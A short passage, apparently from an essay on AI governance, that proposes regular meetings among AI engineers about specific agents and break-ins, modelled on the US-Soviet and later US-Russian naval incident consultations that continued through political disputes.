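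Regular meetings between specialists seem to be the practice that transfers best to AI safety. American and Soviet officers met every year to discuss particular ships and dates, and American and Russian delegations were still holding these consultations in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy. AI engineers could discuss particular agents and break-ins in the same way. Their meetings might continue through a trade dispute, as the naval meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.
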